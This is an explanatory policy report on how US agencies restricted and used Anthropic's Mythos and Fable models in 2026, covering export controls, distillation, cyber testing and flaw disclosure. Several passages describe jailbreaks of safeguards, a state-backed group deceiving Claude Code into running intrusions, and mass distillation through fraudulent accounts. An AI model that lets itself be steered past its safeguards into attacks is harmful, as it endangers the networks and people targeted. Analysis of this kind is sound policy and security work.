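# How the US Commerce Department and the security agencies weigh the risks and uses of frontier AI models

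## The agencies and the models in dispute

In 2026 the United States government restricted the strongest commercial AI models as dangerous technology while its own security agencies sought to use them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the dispute centred on two from the American developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The order was meant to keep the models from foreign adversaries, but parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency for signals intelligence and the security of classified systems, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of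 the two people who spoke to Defense One thought the agency might still use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

Officials consider who else could get a frontier model and what the United States could do with it. A foreign government or a criminal group might steal the model, use it through an ordinary account, trick it past its restrictions or copy its abilities. The United States could use it to defend its own networks, collect intelligence or attack others' networks. The same skills create both the risks and the uses. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever is using it, so every improvement increases both the harm of losing it to a rival and the disadvantage of going without it. President Trump addressed both concerns in a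 single memorandum on June 5, which Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described as an attempt to speed up military and intelligence use of AI while hardening the systems against foreign theft.

### Mythos and Fable

Mythos is Anthropic's line of restricted models. The company announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 and kept it from the general public because of its skill at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. One in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.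 These results come from Anthropic itself, but an outside user had similar success. Two weeks after the launch, Mozilla announced that it had found and patched 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview.

Only a chosen group could use Mythos. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, began with eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Defense One, citing a US official, reported that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weak points, also got Mythos through Glasswing.

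On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model under two names, with different safeguards for each. Fable 5 went to the general public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Anthropic said in its launch post that separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The weaker model also answers apparent attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to give it some of Fable's abilities. These switches occur in under 5% of sessions, according to the company. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity block for Mythos 5. Anyone with a reliable way around Fable's classifiers would therefore have much of what Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users, which helps explain why a worry about the public version led to an order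 covering both.

### Weights, remote access and jailbreaks

A developer's most valuable possession is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines without the developer's involvement. Ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send requests through a website or a programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return the answers. The developer can log those requests, refuse some and close accounts. This control also allowed Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide within hours of receiving a letter.

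Export law is poorly suited to remote access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out that the weights of American models stay in the United States while people all over the world use the models' abilities through cloud services. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the export would then be the weights, each act of running the model for a user, or the ability itself. The regulations cover sending someone a file, but they don't settle how to treat a service that replies in real time to anyone with an account.

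Developers safeguard models in layers, training them to decline certain requests, putting classifiers around them and monitoring how customers use them. Anthropic keeps Mythos-class traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. A jailbreak gets a model to do what these safeguards should block, and its seriousness depends largely on how much it unlocks. A narrow jailbreak extracts some blocked help in particular circumstances, while a universal one opens up a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. The company also thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks altogether.

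The June order seems to have resulted from a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic insisted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same work. Commerce gave no reasons in its letter, so this account is Anthropic's alone.

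### What each agency can and cannot do

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Eight federal bodies help oversee or use them under older statutes and two documents that Trump signed in June. These are Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), and the June 5 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

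The most forceful power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, BIS can require a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad. It can also require one before the company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules call a deemed export. Without first writing a general rule, BIS can send a single company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence, and the June order took that form. Bloomberg reporters saw the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. BIS lacks a settled legal basis for using this power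 on a model. Mondaq's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls two of its positions novel: that an AI model falls under the export rules, and that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

Commerce's testers work in another part of the department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their unit began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change followed a presidential directive that federal agencies stop using the words "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super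 Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and serves as industry's main contact in government. By May it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

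Because those agreements are voluntary, the testers cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. Gold put the staff at roughly 30 and the yearly budget at under $15 million in *'It feels like early COVID'*, an August report for CNN; the British institute has three times the staff.

The NSA is responsible for the classified side of testing. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides, after consulting others, whether a model's hacking ability passes the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, the organisations that get it early. The director's finding cannot stop a release by itself, because Trump wrote into the order that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. The agency is also a customer, and its own work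 depends on what a developer will supply and what other parts of the government allow, as its analysts found out in June.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The Pentagon defends its own networks, buys AI for the armed forces, and can push a supplier out of defence work by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did this to Anthropic in early 2026, in a dispute over limits on military use. The declaration affects a company's defence business but does not let the Pentagon control who else may use a model.

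The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, looks after civilian networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. Trump's order also told it to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA has to rely on persuasion and what it can offer these outside bodies.

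The Treasury is responsible for setting up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can divide up the search for software flaws, confirm what they find and distribute fixes. It also works with the NSA and CISA to develop the classified test and the voluntary access scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted, however, that the Treasury had made no specific request for clearinghouse funds in its 2027 budget.

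Two offices mainly coordinate. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office for cybersecurity policy, is consulted on the clearinghouse, the classified threshold and the access scheme, but Executive Order 14409 gives it no decisions of its own. Its influence comes from being close to the president. The order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The June memorandum, however, gives the director, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA the shared task of helping companies protect data centres and advanced models. The director's role grew considerably in October, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, who holds the post, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*,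 reported that Clayton's new brief includes domestic technology and economic policy. Commerce kept responsibility for export licensing.

### Commerce's two jobs

Commerce is supposed to help sell American technology abroad as well as restrict it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* described the department as central to the administration's plans to promote AI exports and lead on international standards. The testing unit's mandate from NIST also includes guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards.

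The two jobs are compatible as long as the restrictions are narrow. For example, a control aimed at Chinese military intelligence denies a rival the technology with little loss of sales elsewhere. The June letter was much broader, requiring a licence for every destination and every foreign person, including allies. Foreign businesses that had built on an American model learned that Washington could remove it without warning. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the episode "a massive wake-up call" in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Gomez competes with Anthropic and had reason to say so, but American executives had worried about the same thing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier urged the government to promote worldwide adoption of American AI.

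Commerce also has a smaller role in security planning than its powers would suggest. The June memorandum went to fifteen senior officials, including the Secretary of State and the National Cyber Director, but not to the Commerce Secretary. Executive Order 14409 gives the department only a consulting role in model testing, through the director of NIST, and names neither BIS nor the testing unit. Ten days after Trump signed that order, Commerce used the only power that could take a model off the market.

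### Main events, April to November 2026

- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing.
- **May 5:** CAISI announces testing agreements with three more developers, then takes the notice down within days.
- **June 2:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members.
- **June 12:** Commerce requires a licence for any foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models.
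- **June 26 to 30:** Commerce exempts trusted partners from the Mythos 5 rule, then lifts the controls on both models.
- **October 4:** Trump puts the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.
- **November 9:** Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

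## How a model's capabilities can reach an adversary

Capability leakage happens when a model's abilities reach people the government wants to exclude, even if nobody steals the model. A weapons engineer might get working code from an American chatbot, or a company might train its own system on millions of the chatbot's answers and keep the capabilities it gains. The main channels give an adversary different things, and a control that closes one may have no effect on another.

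| Channel | What the adversary gets | How long the loss lasts | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model | Permanently | Security at the developer |
| Remote use by foreign customers | Answers and finished work | Access ends with the account, but the work remains | Identity and location checks, or a licence rule for access |
| Bypassed safeguards | Answers the developer meant to refuse | Until the developer closes the gap | Classifiers and monitoring |
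| Distillation | A weaker copy | Permanently | Detection of bulk querying, limits on computing power, sanctions |
| Staff and contractors | Anything from a login to the weights and the know-how | A login can end in minutes; knowledge stays | Vetting, internal access limits, the deemed-export rule |

### Stolen weights

Theft of the weights would be the most serious loss, because the thief could keep training the model as well as use it. Running it for many users would still take a large stock of advanced chips, so chip controls would limit the damage. An export licence restricts the company that owns the weights but not a hacker who steals them. In 2026, the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of using models' answers to copy them, not of stealing weights. The argument for guarding weights therefore depends much more on the harm a theft would do than on any published case.

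### Foreign customers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but resellers get around this restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed suspect traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

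Some of the people who got through were doing military work. One user, whom Anthropic associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, had Claude draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system and help with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Another built about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences, and at one point the default scenario included 12 targets in Taiwan. Users can keep any designs they have already saved after their accounts are closed.

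Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that, apart from one distillation case, all the misuse the company caught involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic can report only what it detects, but on this evidence an order confined to the top two models would not have affected most of the known foreign misuse.

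### Bypassed safeguards

A jailbreak yields answers while the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can usually fix the vulnerability. The adversary keeps whatever it obtained in the meantime, which can be a lot. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers posed as a legitimate security firm carrying out authorised tests. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points.

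Cody concluded that no export restriction could have prevented this, because a defender's request looks the same as an attacker's. That is a fair point about a single request, but a developer who sees thousands of requests from linked accounts has more evidence to tell them apart. Safeguards can also make an attacker give up. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences harder to break and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The account comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in Fable's reputation.

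### Distillation

Distillation gives an adversary its own model, which no American company can switch off. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and The Straits Times carried its report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in November. Other copiers also want the model's reasoning. Anthropic described prompts in which the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response.

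Distillation is legal in itself, and developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build rival systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explained that a copy's quality depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who led the American complaints, conceded in a memo quoted by Asia Times that such copies do not match the original's full performance.

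In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. On April 23, Kratsios told federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the same three companies, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A House committee had just advanced a bill that would require the government to publicly name the entities doing the copying and let the president sanction them.

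*Just Security* favoured sanctions but acknowledged that the debate relied on disclosures by the companies complaining, and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one Chinese lab. The NSA, CISA and the FBI were much firmer in a joint advisory on September 8. They named six companies, called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and accused Moonshot of drawing on 18 American models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the claims were groundless and the practice common worldwide, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported. Moonshot had already denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture.

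Anthropic's later figures are far larger than those from February. The company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of almost three million a day, Infobae reported. These figures measure the scale of the effort, not how much it improved Alibaba's models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, data and model design.

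Anthropic argued that copies also tend to lack the original's protections, and that companies that publish their weights spread the copied abilities to everyone. Developers can watch for repetitive questions from linked accounts, but their lawyers worry that sharing what they find with competitors could breach antitrust law. Commerce could add the copiers to its Entity List, which would require American firms to get a licence before supplying them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised that threat in July, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Commerce had not acted on it by mid-October.

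### Staff and contractors

In April a small group gained access to one of the most closely held American models without great technical skill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that one member's work for an outside contractor helped the group get in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group guessed the model's web address. They reportedly did not use it for hacking, and Anthropic found no evidence that the breach had touched its core systems. Anthropic could cut off the group's access, and the group apparently obtained nothing it could run without the company.

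A rule about nationality would not have fixed the main weakness, since a contractor of any nationality can share a login. The deemed-export rule is better suited to foreign employees who work with the weights or training methods. Applied too broadly, it also disrupts the companies it protects. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American labs as high as 70% in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, and inferred that such a ban locks out most of the labs' engineers. That is probably an overstatement, because some foreign-born engineers have become American citizens, but the share who have not could still be large.

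### How far behind the Chinese models are

Denying an adversary a model works only while the adversary cannot get something comparable elsewhere. Critics of the June order first pointed to another American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce left on the market. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, though Cody noted that Mythos Preview had finished the same exercise more often. This objection applies more to how Commerce drew the order than to denial itself, because the government can restrict any American model. Graylin and Rosenwasser reported that officials soon extended restrictions to GPT-5.6.

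Washington has no such power over Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The testing unit CAISI has published the government's main measurements of how good they are. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to declare that American AI "dominates".

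In its second evaluation, released on May 1, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It rated the model the most capable Chinese system it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Moving software between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
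| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the combined score with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted all the abilities and difficulties together, then rescaled the abilities so that a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are more than ten times as high. To convert the score into a lag in months, CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, an American model of similar ability that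 was about eight months old.

The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 about level with American models only two months old. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of the tasks were private, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them. CAISI belongs to a department with a stake in American superiority, but it also published findings favorable to DeepSeek, including lower costs than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The hacking result matters most for the Mythos dispute, but it calls for some caution because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% score from a sample of the tasks.

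If the eight-month lag held, an open Chinese model would match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 in about December. The wait could be longer, because CAISI compared publicly released models and Mythos Preview was not one. It could also be shorter, given that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, alarmed American officials. CAISI has published no newer measurement of the gap. In June the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings, and Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, protested the decision in a letter.

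Graylin and Rosenwasser argued that Chinese models had already reached or approached the frontier. They cited the Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Price and convenience drive much of that traffic, so it is weak evidence about hacking ability, but it shows that foreign customers who lose an American model have alternatives. Z.ai released an open model the day after the June order and advertised that no border could restrict access to it.

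### What a delay is worth

Supporters of denial can accept that rivals will catch up, because even a few months' head start can produce a lasting improvement in security. Once a system's owner installs the fix for a software flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against it. A House Homeland Security Committee aide made this case in May after a demonstration of Mythos, and wanted federal agencies to find and patch flaws before foreign adversaries or criminals exploited them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. Project Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws before the June shutdown, Cody wrote.

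The argument holds only if defenders can use the model and install the fixes in time. Fortune (2026) reported on April 24 that AI could find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders might be left exposed. The June order also failed to keep the model available to defenders, because Anthropic's shutdown cut off Mythos 5 for everyone, including those in Glasswing.

Later in the year, other controls seem to have caused some delay. Z.ai missed its November target for a flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The same person expected new US limits on computing power to delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US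 chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These are anonymous accounts of company plans, which often slip. Z.ai did release a smaller upgrade in November.

Graylin and Rosenwasser drew the opposite lesson from three years of chip controls. They argued that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and that the pressure may have pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. Anthropic replied, in effect, that a good deal of this progress came from copying American models, so it did not prove that the controls had failed. If Anthropic is right, blocking distillation should widen the gap again. The delay of a Z.ai model is some evidence for that view, but one delay cannot show how much of China's progress came from training on the outputs of American models.

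### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the June order

Commerce had tried to control models before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. BIS would refuse applications for China and other countries under arms embargoes. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told the magazine that every existing model fell below the threshold, and that a lot of training did not in itself make a model risky.

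The provision on models covered transfers of weights but not the answers a foreign customer gets from a chatbot. In May 2025, days before the compliance date, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule.

Thirteen months later, in June, Commerce used a disputed reading of its export powers to impose a much stricter control on two models. The 2025 rule was public and applied to any company whose model passed the threshold, but Commerce dropped it before companies had to comply. The June order applied to a single company and covered every kind of foreign access to the models, not just access to their weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser called it the first American export control on a model instead of chips.

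The order covered distillation of Mythos and Fable, since anyone distilling a model has to use it. But it left Opus available, and Alibaba was copying Opus on a huge scale in the same months.

Since November 19, a BIS rule on remote access has required certain overseas data centres to have a licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. This limits both ordinary training and distillation, which trains a model on copied answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that measures against distillation would have an earlier effect, on updates to existing models, while the computing limits would constrain the large training runs behind new flagships. BIS is reviewing applications case by case, and some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February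 17, 2027 to get permission to continue.

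## Why intelligence agencies want access to the same models

The NSA looks for software flaws so that it can protect the government's classified systems, whose security it oversees, from foreign spies and break into foreign networks itself. General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military force that defends the Pentagon's networks and carries out cyberattacks.

General Joshua M. Rudd told a House subcommittee on April 16 that AI tools help the NSA stay ahead of foreign adversaries who are building their own (*Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). Twelve days later, in his *Posture Statement* for Cyber Command (2026), he told senators that AI was improving "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control". He named no model, but said that some pilot projects were already affecting operations. He also said the advantage goes to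 the side that builds, deploys and updates its models fastest while denying rivals the same advantage. Commerce's export controls are meant to deny rivals that advantage, but the June order was broad enough to interfere with building, deploying and updating models.

### Uses for a model that finds flaws

A flaw is a mistake in a program, and an exploit is a working way to use that mistake. Until recently, finding flaws took skilled people a long time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes how quickly that changed. An AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and reports of such finds stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

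In April, two sources said that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* later reported that the NSA first tested its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring attacks.

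Testing its own systems is the least controversial use, because the agency can fix the flaws it finds without harming anyone else. Civilian agencies also wanted this help but had to wait. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, did not have the model, although Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do. By July CISA was using Mythos to scan government code, according to Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Reuters report. Two sources said the scans had found many flaws, but did not say how serious the flaws were or how much code CISA had checked.

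Flaws in commercial software present a harder choice, since the same Microsoft product may run on American, allied and Chinese computers. The NSA can report a flaw so that Microsoft fixes it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it. Two former officials discussed the appeal of secrecy in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Mythos and National Power*. Michael Sulmeyer, who ran cyber policy at the Pentagon, described hacking as a race between an attacker who knows of a flaw and defenders who must find it, fix it and distribute the fix. If only the attacker knows, he said, "it's pretty open season". Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, thought a state would quietly use a model that can find such flaws to collect intelligence and get inside networks before a conflict, and would have good reason not to advertise what it could do.

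The evidence that the NSA has gone this far is thinner. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times reported in June that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there to adapt it. The report left unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. In August the New York Times described the use as experimental. Current and former officials told the paper that the NSA was testing the defences of US military networks and measuring how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Finding a weakness in a foreign network is a step towards breaking in, but neither account establishes that the agency has broken into anything with Mythos.

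Running a model also shows the agency what rivals some months behind may soon be able to do. A single supplier's model is too narrow a sample for this. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference in Maryland in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them or say which models the NSA uses or whether it had received an unreleased one. He said people would still check that the agency's use of the models complied with surveillance law.

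In a June memorandum, Trump told the agencies to avoid depending on any single company, which gave them another reason to use several developers. The NSA's loss of access to Mythos 5 that month showed the danger of relying on one. The White House left open-weight models out of the voluntary testing programme, but the NSA can download them like anyone else.

Defense One pointed out that "access" can mean several things. The NSA might use a model on the company's own service, run a version inside a government system or receive it only to test classified networks. The difference matters to a spy agency because Anthropic could use its 30-day log of Mythos-class traffic to see which systems the agency was probing. A version inside a government system would avoid that and would probably be harder for an outsider to switch off.

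### The test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Banking Committee hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named Rudd as his source. The Economist repeated the quotation, and social media users turned it into a report that an AI had hacked the NSA.

A US official told the Associated Press on June 23 that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together under Project Glasswing. The official said Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally. He thought the result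 must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions (Straight Arrow News, *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*).

There was no outside breach, and the public evidence supports the claim that Mythos found flaws quickly, but not that it broke in. The correction comes from one anonymous official, and the NSA declined to comment. Nobody has published how many systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were, or whether the testers gave Mythos a starting point inside the networks. That last detail matters considerably because agencies keep classified networks off the public internet, so getting in is much of the difficulty. Warner's purpose also got lost as the quotation spread. He was arguing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, as The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*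 (2026) noted.

### What British testers measured

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its methods and scores, so its results are easier to interpret. It first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

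The institute then ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic soon supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" three times, after one success in ten attempts in an earlier count. The institute also measured the length of hacking task, in hours of expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that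 this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. An agency that relied on a single test for a year would be badly out of date, which is a fair argument for continuing access.

These simulations were easier than real targets. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Classified networks should be well defended, so fuller results from the American exercise would be especially informative.

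### Patching a flaw or keeping it

A flaw that the NSA keeps for its own use also stays open in American hospitals, banks and government offices that run the same software. A foreign service that finds the flaw independently can use it against them. Reporting the flaw protects those users, but the NSA can then no longer use it to spy on targets that install the fix.

The government settles these cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means competing interests. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) made disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It applies to newly discovered flaws that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. A review board of ten departments and agencies decides. Its members include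 Commerce and the Pentagon, whose representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA also serves as the board's secretariat and must stay neutral in that role.

A flaw goes through these steps:

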